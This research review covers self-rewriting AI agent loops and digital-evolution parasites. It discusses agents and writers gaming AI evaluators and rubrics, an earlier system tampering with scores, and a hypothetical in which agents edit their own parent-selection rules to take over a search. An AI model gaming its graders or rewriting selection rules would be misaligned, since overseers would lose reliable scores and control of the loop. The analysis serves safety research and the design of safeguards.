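The growing list of opponents produced more robust programs. Kumar and colleagues ran the full process from 96 different starting warriors and tested the winners on 317 human warriors that had not been used to select them. The average share of human warriors that a winner beat or tied rose over the rounds, and one of the best winners reached 84.5%. Cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A were 77% less common when new warriors faced up to ten predecessors than when they faced only the latest one.

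Over the rounds, the winners of separate runs also became more alike in their results against the human warriors, while their code stayed as varied as before. This convergence was weak and showed up only in statistics over many runs. The method itself makes each run settle down somewhat, because adding a tenth opponent changes the test much less than adding a second, but this doesn't explain why runs with different starting points converged on similar behaviour. If the same happened in agent loops, comparing source code would overstate how differently the resulting agents behave.

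Digital Red Queen is a mild form of co-evolution, since only the newest program evolves and past winners stay on the list of opponents unchanged. It also needs no evaluator, because a program has either crashed or not. Papers and proofs do need one, and an evaluator that evolves can get worse as well as better.

### One epoch of the Red Queen Gödel Machine

Iacob and colleagues built the Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) to let evaluators evolve without losing their connection to the task. Each version in its archive is a folder of code that contains agents for a task, such as writing papers, agents that evaluate the results, and a meta-agent that edits the whole folder, including its own code. The only code the meta-agent can't edit is the code that runs the search and keeps the scores. Like the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the RQGM favours parents whose descendants have done well.

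The system divides the run into epochs and freezes one evaluator at the start of each. That evaluator grades the output of every task agent until the epoch ends, so all the agents in an epoch face the same standard.

The edits also produce new evaluators, which the system tests on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For paper reviewers, the answers are human decisions to accept or reject real papers. For proof graders, they are human grades on solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems. For code reviewers, the answer is whether a code change passed the tests in the benchmark DeepSWE. The meta-agent can see results on separate training examples but never on the examples used for selection. This is stricter than in AIDE², whose rewriting agent could read the private grades.

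At the end of the epoch, the system ranks the current evaluator and its challengers by a cautious estimate of their accuracy on the anchor. The estimate is the 5th percentile of a probability distribution based on each evaluator's right and wrong answers. A challenger replaces the current evaluator only if its estimate is higher.

After replacing an evaluator, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one and keeps the others, such as results from executable tests. It regrades saved outputs when the search returns to them. In a control run that kept the old scores, new evaluators barely changed the ranking of agents because the old judgements outweighed the new ones. *DUET* (2026) instead updates both the agent that solves tasks and the agent that grades them in every round.

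Replacing the evaluator often would require a lot of regrading, so RQGM allows it only after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, this limits the total number of regradings to 24,576. Regrading everything after every evaluation would take about 75 million.

### The 2η bound

The replacement rule comes with a guarantee. Let *Q(e)* be the accuracy that evaluator *e* would have on the complete anchor, and suppose that the system's estimate for each candidate is off by at most η. If the candidate with the highest estimate wins, then

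$$Q(e_{\text{new}})\ \ge\ Q(e_{\text{old}})-2\eta$$

The factor of 2 is needed because the two estimates can be wrong in opposite directions. If η is 5 percentage points, an evaluator with a true accuracy of 80% might get an estimate of 75%, while a challenger with a true accuracy of 71% gets 76%. The challenger would then replace the evaluator despite being 9 points less accurate, which is close to the maximum possible loss of 2η, or 10 points.

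The bound covers one replacement, so ten replacements could in principle lower accuracy by 20η. If every candidate has answered every question in the anchor, the ranking requires no estimation, and each replacement adds at least one right answer. An anchor of 100 questions therefore allows at most 100 replacements.

All of this concerns accuracy on the anchor. An evaluator that becomes more accurate there could still misjudge the new papers, proofs and code that the agents produce.

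### Two more tasks solved on DeepSWE

DeepSWE has 113 programming tasks. Iacob and colleagues used 28 for training, 57 for selection and 28 for the final test. RQGM's best coding agent passed 23 of the test tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for a baseline that used the same kind of search with a fixed evaluator. When the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, could reason for longer, the lead was two tasks at medium effort and one at high effort. Even if RQGM's agent solved every task the baseline solved and two more, this would be weak evidence that it is better, because when two equally good agents differ on two tasks, the same agent solves both half the time.

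The co-evolved reviewer probably did little to guide the search towards this agent. The reviewer changed eleven times during the run, and all but the last version accepted more than 80% of the code changes that failed the tests. Iacob and colleagues write that these reviewers gave the search almost no signal. The last one accepted only 21% of failing changes, but the winning agent already existed when it took over, so it could at most have helped select that agent from the archive. It also rejected most of the good changes, accepting only 35% of those that passed.

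Work on the reviewer may also have helped because 83% of accepted code edits changed parts shared by the coder and the reviewer or changed both roles, so an improvement meant for one could benefit the other. The result may also be due to luck, since each method was run only once. The winning agent's last edit let it add new tests without changing existing ones, and the baseline had found much the same rule.

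On Polyglot, RQGM scored 71.7% and the baseline scored 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166, but RQGM used fewer tokens.

One experiment did use repeated runs, but it changed the tasks instead of the evaluator. Agents wrote the reward functions used to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk. In five runs the task stayed the same, and in another five the researchers added larger obstacles on a schedule they set. The agents then had to write rewards for jumping, which had not been part of the search. All five runs with obstacles produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of the five without. This supports varying the tasks, although with five runs each the difference could be due to chance.

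### Papers and proofs

RQGM's largest gains were in writing papers. Each writer produced 100 papers from given titles and abstracts, and four AI reviewers judged them. The table shows the share that each reviewer accepted. The last row is calculated from the others and leaves out the reviewer that RQGM evolved.

| Reviewer | Baseline writer | RQGM writer at similar cost | Best RQGM writer |
|---|---|---|---|
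| Sakana AI's hand-written reviewer | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Reviewer from HyperAgents, an earlier self-rewriting system | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| Reviewer evolved by the baseline | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| Reviewer evolved by RQGM | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Mean of all four | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |
| Mean without RQGM's own | 25.7% | 42.0% | 43.7% |

The advantage holds even with the reviewer that the baseline evolved, so it doesn't depend on RQGM's own reviewer. Most of it also appeared after a similar amount of search. Finding the best writer took five times as many tokens and added less than two points.

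It is less clear that the papers were better, since no human expert read them. The writing agents began as a single call to a language model, and none of the edits listed for the winning agent let it run experiments. Several of those edits dealt with length and formatting, including one that recovered papers wrapped in the wrong format. So the acceptance rate may mostly reflect how well the papers persuade AI reviewers.

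RQGM's apparent lead on proofs disappears when its own evaluator's scores are excluded. Each agent attempted 20 Olympiad problems, and three AI graders marked the proofs from 0 to 7. RQGM's best agent averaged 4.33, compared with 4.07 for a pipeline designed by people and 3.73 for the baseline. Without the scores from the grader that had evolved alongside it, RQGM's agent averaged 4.03 and the human-designed pipeline 4.08. The standard errors are about 0.4, so none of these gaps is reliable. The human-designed pipeline earned full marks in 55.0% of gradings, compared with 48.3% for RQGM's agent.

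All three graders gave full marks to 55% of the proofs from the human-designed pipeline. RQGM's agent got full marks on 60% of its proofs from its own grader, but on only 40% and 45% from the other two. One would expect this gap if the agent had learned to tailor its proofs to its grader. But that grader, which co-evolved with the agent, also matched human grades best in a separate test, so it may have correctly given full marks to good proofs that the others scored too low. Human grading of these proofs could show which explanation is right. *Who Evaluates the Evaluator* (2026), an informal account by Iacob and colleagues of their project, calls the gains on proofs narrow.

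### A reviewer trained on its predecessor's mistakes

The baseline's reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. To correct this, RQGM collects the AI-written papers that a displaced reviewer had accepted, and it rewards later reviewers for rejecting them. The score becomes

$$Q_P=\tfrac12\,p_+ +\tfrac14\,p_- +\tfrac14\,r_P$$

where *p₊* is the reviewer's accuracy on human papers that deserve acceptance, *p₋* its accuracy on human papers that deserve rejection, and *r_P* the share of the collected AI papers that it rejects. A reviewer that rejects everything scores 0.5, and so does one that accepts everything, so neither shortcut pays.

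The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29 to 31% of those by RQGM's writers. It agreed with human decisions 80% of the time, compared with 84% for RQGM's earlier reviewers and 88% for the baseline's. The test set held 50 accepted and 50 rejected papers, so these figures imply that it approved about 31 of the accepted papers and 1 of the rejected ones. One of the earlier, less strict reviewers approved about 37 and 3.

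Iacob and colleagues describe the new reviewer as equally stringent on AI and human work. Equal acceptance rates would show this only if the two groups of papers were equally good. Human reviewers had accepted half the human papers, but nobody knows how many of the AI papers deserved acceptance. If none did, a fair reviewer would have rejected them all. The method also treats every AI paper in the collection as wrongly accepted, although some may have been accepted for good reasons.

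### When the anchor itself is wrong

RQGM relies on its anchor to keep the evaluator accurate, so errors in the anchor's labels affect which evaluator it selects. Random errors do limited harm because no evaluator can learn to predict them, but systematic errors are worse. Suppose that 10 of an anchor's 100 labels are wrong because the labellers favoured confident writing. An evaluator that judges correctly scores 90, while one that shares the bias can score 100. The replacement rule then promotes the biased evaluator, and the writers evolve to sound confident. The 2η bound still holds because it compares evaluators with the labels, not with the truth.

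Executable tests don't remove the problem. The labels used to score DeepSWE's code reviewers depend on whether the code passed the benchmark's tests. If a change passed by exploiting a loophole, the anchor lists it as good, and a reviewer that rejects it loses a point.

RQGM's agents cannot alter the labels, which rules out the kind of tampering seen in DGM. But Iacob and colleagues point out that a fixed anchor confines evaluators to distinctions the labels already make, which limits how far they can improve. *GrowLoop* (2026), a method for evaluating conversations, extends its anchor. When its scoring rubric cannot account for new cases, it sends them to human annotators and adds their labels. If a loop did this with its own agents' output, any output that fooled the annotators would become part of the anchor.

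*Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds an evaluator out of small detectors, each of which looks for one kind of flaw, and evolves it together with the agent's skills. The search tries to match the labels on ten examples and takes into account how far evaluators agree on unlabelled outputs. A second set of labelled examples, which the search never reads, serves as an audit, because when many evaluators are tried, one can easily match ten labels by luck.

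On code generation, database queries and report writing, the loop produced 88 to 110% as much improvement with the evolved evaluator as with correct answers or the best available rubric. When the researchers removed the anchor-based safeguards, the evaluator collapsed into easy agreement and detected nothing useful.

The agent's skills still ended up gaming the rubric for reports. An independent judge detected this, and adding one detector fixed it. Another judge then preferred the new reports to the original ones in 77% of the comparisons that had a clear winner. RQGM also has held-out examples, but it uses them only to score the finished agents, so an evaluator with this flaw could keep directing the search until the run ended. An outside judge can detect the problem sooner, but only while the loop doesn't select on its verdicts, since selecting on them would make the judge's score open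 to gaming too.

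## Which code survives many rounds of rewriting

An evaluator can accurately measure how well agents solve tasks now and still favour the wrong parents, because later rounds depend on the versions that descend from those parents. A high-scoring agent may have such tangled code that most edits break it, while a weaker agent may be easy to improve.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models this difference. A program's fitness in the model is the computing power that people give to its descendants, which sets how many offspring it has. A lineage that averages three offspring per program in the first generation and one in each of the next three triples over four generations. Another that averages one in the first generation and two in each of the next three grows eightfold, although its founder had fewer offspring. Harris calls the long-run growth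 factor per generation the lineage exponent. It is a geometric mean, about 1.32 for the first lineage and 1.68 for the second over these four generations, and it determines which lineages eventually prevail.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) applies a similar idea to coding agents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, use the biological term "clade" for an agent together with all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) is the expected score of the best agent that its clade will contain when the search ends. Nobody knows this number during the search, so HGM estimates it by pooling the test results of the whole clade:

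$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}=\frac{\text{tasks solved by all agents in the clade}}{\text{tasks attempted by all agents in the clade}}$$

In the following example, agents A and B each have two children, and every agent has attempted 60 tasks.

| | Own result | First child | Second child | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 (50%) | 24 (40%) | 21 (35%) | 75 of 180 (42%) |
| Agent B | 24 (40%) | 33 (55%) | 36 (60%) | 93 of 180 (52%) |

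DGM's rule for choosing parents would pick A almost twice as often as B because A has the higher score, while HGM's estimate ranks B first. DGM can also pick B's successful children directly, so the methods differ here mainly on which of the two older agents should get another child.

Pooling gives more weight to agents that have attempted more tasks. HGM tests high scorers more often, which pulls the estimate towards the best agents in the clade. If B's second child had solved 144 of 240 tasks, still 60%, B's pooled result would rise to 56%.

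HGM also separates testing from editing. DGM gives each new agent a batch of tests, while HGM runs one agent on one task and then chooses again. For each agent, it draws a random success rate that is plausible given the results so far, and it picks the agent with the highest rate. This method, called Thompson sampling, keeps picking some agents with few results, because their plausible rates cover a wide range. HGM creates new agents only as test results accumulate, so 800 tests allow about 55 agents.

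### How well a score predicts later scores

Wang and colleagues compared HGM with DGM and with SICA, another coding agent that edits itself. After each run, they correlated the number each method had used to judge an agent with the best score among that agent's descendants. For HGM, they calculated this number without the agent's own tests or the whole branch containing its best descendant, so that the prediction did not use the result it was meant to predict. The weighted correlations give more weight to predictions based on more tests.

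| Method and predictor | SWE-bench Verified, weighted | SWE-bench Verified, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA, agent's own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| DGM, agent's own score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| HGM, pooled clade result | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

An agent's own score accounted for at most a fifth of the variation in its best descendant's score. Wang and colleagues conclude that skill at coding tasks differs from potential for improvement. But luck would also weaken the correlation, because a score on 60 tasks is noisy and descendants do not inherit the noise. Pooling results from many relatives averages out the noise, so the pooled estimate could predict better even if the best agents always had the best descendants. Each of the three methods also produced its own tree of agents, so the rows do not compare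 predictors on the same data.

HGM scored highest on both benchmarks, by a small margin. All three methods started from the same agent and were allowed 800 tests. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the agent's score rose from 40.0% to 56.7% with HGM, 53.3% with DGM and 50.0% with SICA, which ran into repeated errors after 360 tests. On Polyglot, it rose from 20.3% to 30.5% with HGM, 27.1% with DGM and 25.4% with SICA. HGM's lead over DGM is about two tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be luck. HGM also used less than half as many processor hours as DGM on SWE-bench and about a seventh as many on Polyglot, but it ran edits and tests in parallel, so the choice of parents may have contributed little to the reduction.

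In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, HGM raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the final agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent using the same model. The improvement carried over to new tasks, but there is little evidence that judging agents by their descendants caused it.

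### What an archive protects

A loop can choose an old agent because of its descendants only if it has kept that agent. DGM without an archive reached 23% on SWE-bench, compared with 50% for the full system. Zhang and colleagues explain that one bad edit made later improvements harder because the loop could not go back to an earlier version.

The full system could return to earlier agents, and it could also continue from an agent that looked worse. The lineage of its best agent includes two versions, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents but had descendants that beat every earlier agent. A loop that accepted only higher scores would have discarded both. The two versions may really have been worse than their parents, or they may just have had bad luck in the test, but an archive helps in either case.

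*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five runs of a successor to DGM. The median score at predicting whether conferences accepted papers was 0.710 with an archive and 0.0 without one. At designing rewards for training a robot, the median was 0.372 with an archive and 0.116 without one.

Both comparisons remove the archive and the preference for high scores at the same time. Neither includes a loop that keeps only its best version so far. AIDE² is such a loop, and it improved without branching. The comparisons therefore show that always building on the latest version is dangerous, but not that a loop needs many branches.

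Searches often abandon most of the programs they produce. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs in which language models evolved programs for mathematics and programming contests. Each run had 100 rounds, but the median chain of edits from the starting program to the best one had only six steps in mathematics and four in the contests.

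Harris's model gives a theoretical reason to preserve old versions. Without further assumptions, fitness in the model can fall forever, because each program may produce a worse successor. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" line of descendants just like itself. An archive similarly keeps each parent unchanged.

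Keeping old versions also keeps their faults. A version with a security hole stays available even after its descendants have lost the hole. If it has a 5% chance of becoming the parent in each round, it has a 79% chance of being chosen at least once in 30 rounds. Repairing the newest agent is therefore not enough. People would have to find the version where the fault began and remove or repair every descendant that still has it, which is possible only if the loop records which version each one came from.

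### Slow programs that tolerate mutation

In digital evolution, mutations can break a program's descendants however fast the program copies itself. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, explain this with two strains. In strain A, one mutation in ten is harmless and the rest are lethal, while in strain B one in five is harmless. If half of all offspring have a mutation, 55% of A's offspring and 60% of B's survive. If every offspring has a mutation, 10% of A's and 20% of B's survive, so B has twice as many living offspring.

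With enough mutation, this advantage can outweigh faster copying. If A copies itself 1.5 times as fast as B and a share *u* of offspring have a mutation, A grows faster as long as

$$1.5\,(1-0.9u)>1-0.8u$$

which holds until *u* reaches about 0.91. Beyond that point, the slower strain wins. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest". On a graph that shows how well each possible program reproduces, the fast program stands on a narrow peak, where a small change leads to a steep fall. The robust program stands on a lower but flatter hill.

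Researchers demonstrated the effect in Avida in 2001. They evolved 40 strains for 1,000 generations, each at both a low and a high mutation rate, and chose the 12 pairs that differed most in copying speed. In every pair, the strain from the low-mutation environment copied itself at least 50% faster, and in two pairs more than ten times faster. The fast strains won every competition at low mutation rates, but the slow strains drove all of them to extinction at high rates.

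Comas, Moya and González-Candelas repeated the competitions in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* (2005) and confirmed the reversal under the original conditions. When they randomised a starting condition that the original experiment had held fixed, the average mutation rate at which the reversal happened rose from about 1.4 to 2.0 mutations per program per generation, and one of the 12 pairs no longer showed a clear pattern. The effect is well supported in Avida, but there is no general threshold that can be applied to other systems.

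### Why evolved programs accumulate useless code

In genetic programming, people evolve programs for a task by changing them at random and swapping pieces between them. The programs often keep growing after their scores have stopped improving, and much of the added code does nothing. Researchers call this bloat and have proposed several explanations.

One explanation for why programs grow is that useless code protects the rest. If a program has 20 working instructions and 20 idle ones, a random change hits a working instruction half the time. With 180 idle instructions, it does so only a tenth of the time, so more of the program's offspring still work. A second explanation is that when a change harmlessly replaces an idle piece of code, it can shorten the program by at most the length of that piece but can lengthen it by much more. A third is that far more long programs than short ones produce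 any given behaviour, so a search that can no longer find improvements drifts towards long programs.

Avida offers some evidence on the first explanation. Wilke and Adami report that programs of fixed length still became more robust at high mutation rates, usually by giving up some speed. Programs therefore don't need extra idle code to be robust, although it may still help when they can grow.

Programs that language models evolve do not always grow. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues analysed, the best mathematics programs ended up about a third longer than the starting program, but the contest programs, which started out large, stayed about the same length. Length alone does not show whether the added lines were useful.

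*SlopCodeBench* (2026) measures waste more directly, in software that coding agents extend repeatedly. It measures the share of lines that are duplicates or match any of 137 patterns of redundant code, and how much complicated branching is concentrated in functions that were already complex. Agents tend to patch new logic into an existing function instead of dividing the work among smaller ones, and one function for searching code grew to 117 lines this way. An agent can produce this waste by meeting each new request with a local patch and leaving the old code alone, so none of the three explanations from genetic programming is needed here.

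A self-rewriting agent could accumulate code in the same way, because a test of its behaviour does not penalise lines that have no effect. AIDE²'s final agent contains a rule that never changed its choices. But long prompts make every call to the model more expensive, and AIDE²'s equal budgets favoured short ones. Such a budget would probably produce short prompts surrounded by untidy code, though this is an inference from one loop.

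### Whether language models create the same pressures

In *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026), language models edited small programs that steer an agent around a grid. Each chain had 300 edits, and the researchers accepted every valid one, so there was no selection. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the edits led back to a program structure that had already appeared, so at most about 20 edits produced a new one. Most of the remaining variation consisted of substitutions such as "left" for "right". Random mutation of the same programs did not converge in this way.

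Code can also persist because the model keeps writing it, even if it gives a program no advantage. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, about 30% of the lines added were identical to lines that the search had deleted earlier. In the Price equation, this reintroduction of deleted code belongs to the transmission term. It would also make unwanted behavior hard to remove from a self-rewriting agent, although neither study measured such agents.

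Survival of the flattest may have a counterpart in agent loops, because many edits break the agent, as about half did in DGM's SWE-bench run. For example, one new agent might solve 50% of tasks and produce a working child from 30% of its edits, while another solves 45% and produces a working child from 60%. DGM would choose the second agent about three quarters as often as the first, but the second would still leave 1.5 times as many working children initially. This advantage would then shrink, because DGM gives less weight to agents that already have working children.

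If this pressure is real, it should favour code that a language model can change safely, such as small functions with clear names and tests that catch mistakes. It could also favour comments that lead the model to leave code unchanged, whether or not the code is useful. Both predictions are inferences from Avida. Rong He found that self-editing produced more working agents, but this does not test either prediction, because the fixed editor was also working on evolved code. The difference probably reflects the skill of the editor. A direct test would have one fixed editor make the same requested changes to early and late agents, then count how many edits work in each group.

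### Hyperagents and the code that makes the edits

DGM's agents carry out edits, but a fixed procedure chooses which edits to request. In a hyperagent, that procedure is part of the code the agent can edit. A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work that the loop scores, with a meta agent, which rewrites the whole program, including itself. The initial meta agent gets little more than the results of earlier versions, the number of rounds left, and an instruction to modify any part of the code.

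Agents can rewrite their prompts, tools, memory and method of planning edits. In the main experiments, they cannot change the language model, the tasks, the scoring or the rule for choosing parents, which resembles DGM's. The table shows median scores on held-out tasks from five runs of each system, with 95% intervals.

| | Predicting decisions on papers | Designing rewards for a robot |
|---|---|---|
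| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with the initial meta agent throughout | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| DGM adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

Editable meta agents clearly beat the fixed one, but their lead over the hand-adapted DGM is not statistically significant. On Polyglot, the hyperagents gained about as much as DGM. The rise from 0.0 on papers exaggerates the improvement in judgement, because the starting agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format. Random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5 if the decisions were evenly split.

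Zhang and colleagues tested the meta agents more directly by transferring hyperagents from the runs on papers and robots to the unfamiliar task of grading solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems. They chose hyperagents whose descendants had improved most, giving less credit for gains many edits later, then froze each meta agent and let it produce up to 50 new agents. The best new agents reached a median accuracy of 0.630, compared with 0.0 for the best produced by the initial meta agent. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620 and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100, so almost all the benefit came from the code that makes edits.

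That code included a record of scores across generations and a memory of what earlier versions had tried. One entry recorded that a recent edit had made the agent accept almost every paper, and a later entry contained a plan to correct this. The record and the memory can spread without raising an agent's own score. If they help an agent produce better children, the children inherit them along with the improvement, and the children's higher scores bring them more offspring. Selection on current scores can therefore favour code that helps only in later generations, provided the code and its results stay in the same lineage.

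The benefit of transfer was mainly speed. In 200-round runs where the meta agents could keep changing, transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and new ones reached 0.610, a difference that could be chance. AIDE²'s ignition test also showed faster early progress but no higher final level. Part of the early lead on Olympiad grading may also come from fixing the answer format sooner, since the starting agents again scored zero because of their answer format.

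### When agents can change the rules of selection

In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), the agent can edit some of the selection rules. One language model plays text-based games through a scaffold and rewrites both the scaffold and the strategy that controls the rewriting. The strategy determines which old version to start from, which new versions to keep and which one to submit at the end. The code that edits the strategy stays fixed, and the agent cannot change how the games are scored.

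With five rounds of rewriting, the editable strategy did better than a fixed one on all four games where the agent made real progress. The smallest gain was from 77.3% to 81.3% on BabyAI, and the largest was from 46.0% to 65.0% on TextWorld. On three groups of held-out levels of a puzzle game, the two were about equal (0.98 against 1.00, 1.00 against 0.96, and 0.36 against 0.34). The comparison appears to rest on one search per game and setting, so luck may account for some of the gains. In one run, the model changed the strategy to keep up to three versions per round instead of one.

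Zhou's design has only one strategy at a time, so strategies do not compete for offspring. They would compete if each agent carried its own rule for choosing parents and the loop used the rules of the agents in its archive. In an archive of 20 equally good agents with equal weights, each has a 5% chance of becoming the next parent. If one agent's code multiplied that agent's weight by ten and the loop applied the change, its chance would rise to 10/29, or 34%. Its children would inherit the code, and the lineage could take over even if it solved no more tasks than the others.

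The Price equation would still describe such a loop, but a large selection term would no longer mean that the test was driving the change, because the number of offspring would depend partly on the agents' own code. A better test might therefore not stop the takeover. Harris's proofs would not cover this case, because they assume that people control fitness and the programs control only the design of their successors. The *Hyperagents* paper reports preliminary experiments with an editable rule for choosing parents, but its main results all come from a fixed rule.

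A loop could let agents propose selection rules without giving them this power. It could test each proposed rule in a separate search, score the resulting agents on tasks that the rule cannot affect, and leave the decision to adopt it to code that no agent can edit. The test searches would have to be long, because a rule that always picks the current best agent may perform well over five rounds but get stuck over fifty. Similarly, when programs in Avida could evolve their own mutation rates, selection for immediate success favoured rates too low for the best long-term adaptation.

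## Parasites and free riders

A lineage that rewrites the selection rules can gain offspring without solving more tasks. A program can get a similar advantage without changing the rules by using other programs' work. In Tierra, programs typically began doing this within the first few million instructions of a run.

### How a Tierra parasite copies itself

The ancestor of every program in Tierra has 80 instructions. In its code, the pattern 1110 marks the end of the program, and 1100 marks the start of the copying routine. Ray describes a mutation in instruction 42 that changes 1100 to 1110. The mutant then locates its end in the wrong place, calculates its length as 45, and copies only its first 45 instructions.

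The resulting 45-instruction program is the parasite. It lacks the copying routine, so it cannot reproduce alone. Near an ancestor, it reproduces as follows:

1. Like the ancestor, it stores its own address and length in its processor and reserves a free block of memory, in this case for 45 instructions.
2. It calls the copying routine. The parasite's own code contains no matching pattern, so the system searches the surrounding memory, usually up to 200 to 400 instructions away, and finds the pattern in a neighbour.
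3. The parasite's processor runs the neighbour's routine. Tierra allows this because its memory protection only prevents programs from writing to one another. The routine copies the program whose address and length are in the processor, which is the parasite.
4. Control returns to the parasite's code, which releases the copy as a new program.

The parasite takes no processor time from the host and leaves its code intact. It harms the host only by competing for space. When the settings favour small programs, the parasite has the advantage, but it needs hosts nearby. When hosts become scarce, most parasites cannot reach a copying routine. Their failed calls count as errors, which move them up the reaper's queue. The hosts then recover, and the two populations rise and fall in turn, like predators and prey.

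### Resistance, hyper-parasites and cheats

Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasite. When Ray placed a parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out, whereas parasites and ancestors coexisted indefinitely. Resistant programs could dominate a run for a long time, but parasites of 51 instructions occasionally invaded. The one that succeeded in Ray's tests descended directly from the 45-instruction parasite, with seven new instructions in place of one old one. Fourteen other parasites of the same length failed against the same host.

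Other hosts, which Ray calls hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. One had 80 instructions, 19 of them different from the ancestor's. When a parasite called this host's copying routine, the routine did not return control to the parasite. The parasite's processor continued through the host's code, which replaced the parasite's stored address and length with the host's own. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the host.

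Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, which left a population of close relatives. Programs of 61 instructions then took over. They could reproduce only next to similar programs, because each relied on a neighbour to pass its processor back to the right place. This cooperation let them be 24% shorter than the ancestor. Cheats of 27 instructions later invaded by sitting between two cooperators and capturing the processor as it passed. The whole sequence took about a billion executed instructions.

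Parasites also kept some hosts from disappearing. Ray switched off mutation and started a population with 20 sizes of host. After 30 million instructions, only the eight smallest were left. When Ray repeated the run with the 45-instruction parasite, 15 sizes of host survived alongside it. This is a single comparison, but later experiments in Avida support the result.

### Replicators that defend themselves by wasting time

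In Stringmol, a program copies whichever other program it binds to, so every program depends on others to reproduce. A parasite is a program that others can copy but that cannot copy them. It needs little code beyond the part that binds, and short programs take less time to copy.

In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) ran 20 populations of programs on a grid where each program could bind only to its neighbours. Twelve populations died out, and eight lasted the full two million time steps. In earlier versions without a grid, any program could meet any other, and parasites could destroy the population at any time. On the grid, replicators spread into empty space while parasites overran the areas behind them.

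The surviving replicators evolved to copy more slowly. In one run that Hickinbotham and colleagues examined in detail, a replicator overwrote its own code with an identical copy before copying its partner. If a replicator has 60 instructions, a parasite has 20, and copying takes one step per instruction, the parasite is copied three times as fast as the replicator. If the copying replicator first spends 60 steps on its own code, the totals become 120 and 80 steps, and the parasite is copied only 1.5 times as fast.

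Replicators later evolved a check in which they handed control to their partner and made a copy only if the partner's code handed control back. This shut out the existing parasites, but not for long. A mutated replicator could lose its ability to copy and still pass the check, because it had inherited the necessary code. New parasites kept arising from replicators this way, and older lines of parasites did not last. After further checks evolved, only 323 of 5,671 reactions were parasitic. Once parasites were rare, faster replicators without elaborate checks became more common, and parasites returned.

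### Parasites and complexity in Avida

Parasites in Avida harm their hosts directly by taking processor time, 80% of it in the main experiments. Hosts need a resource to reproduce, and they get it by performing at least one of nine logic functions. A parasite can infect a host if both perform the same function.

*Host-Symbiont Coevolution in Digital and Microbial Systems* (Zaman, 2014) compared host populations with and without parasites, starting with 50 populations of each kind. The measure of diversity was the Shannon index, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of hosts with a particular set of functions. Parasites raised H by 1.78 (95% interval 1.51 to 2.06), equivalent to about six times as many equally common types. The increase was still 1.15 when mutation stopped halfway through the runs, so parasites also preserved types that already existed. Common host types are easy targets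 for parasites, which gives rare types an advantage.

Parasites also made the hosts' functions more complex. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014), hosts received no extra reward for difficult functions. The hardest one, which takes nearly 20 precisely arranged instructions, still evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of 50 without. Hosts escaped infection by switching to another function, but parasites often kept the ability to infect earlier types of host and came to perform four or five functions each. Returning to an old function therefore gave hosts little protection, and most of the functions they hadn't tried were more complex.

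In Avida, removing the parasites halfway through reduced the hosts' final complexity. Parasites had a weaker effect when they no longer evolved, or when the researchers replayed their recorded changes to new hosts, than when they responded to the hosts. Hillis used the same kind of pressure when he improved sorting networks with evolving test cases. But Avida's hosts gained complexity by avoiding infection, and they received no extra reward for performing harder functions. Complicated code in an agent could similarly defend against other code without helping with the task.

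### When free riding pays

In all three systems, a program gains by leaving out work and using the results of someone else's. A simple model shows when this is enough for it to spread. Suppose that an ordinary program reproduces at rate 1, and that a free rider would reproduce *s* times as fast because it skips some of the work. It can reach what it needs for a share *c* of the time. Finally, its lack of contribution costs it a share *k* of its copies. The free rider spreads if

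$$c\,s\,(1-k)>1$$

Free riding is impossible without a shared resource, because *c* is then zero. Even with one, a free rider must have contact with it often enough to spread. In Tierra, copying does not depend on contribution, so *k* is zero. If copying time were simply proportional to length, *s* for the parasite would be 80/45, or about 1.8, and the parasite would spread as long as it could reach a host more than 56% of the time. If it lost half its copies because it did not contribute, it could not spread even with constant access, because 1.8 × 0.5 is less than 1.

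Stringmol's slow copying defends against parasites by lowering *s*, while its checks and the Avida hosts' switches to new functions lower *c*. The inequality has no term for harm to the host, so Tierra's parasites could spread without taking anything directly from their hosts.

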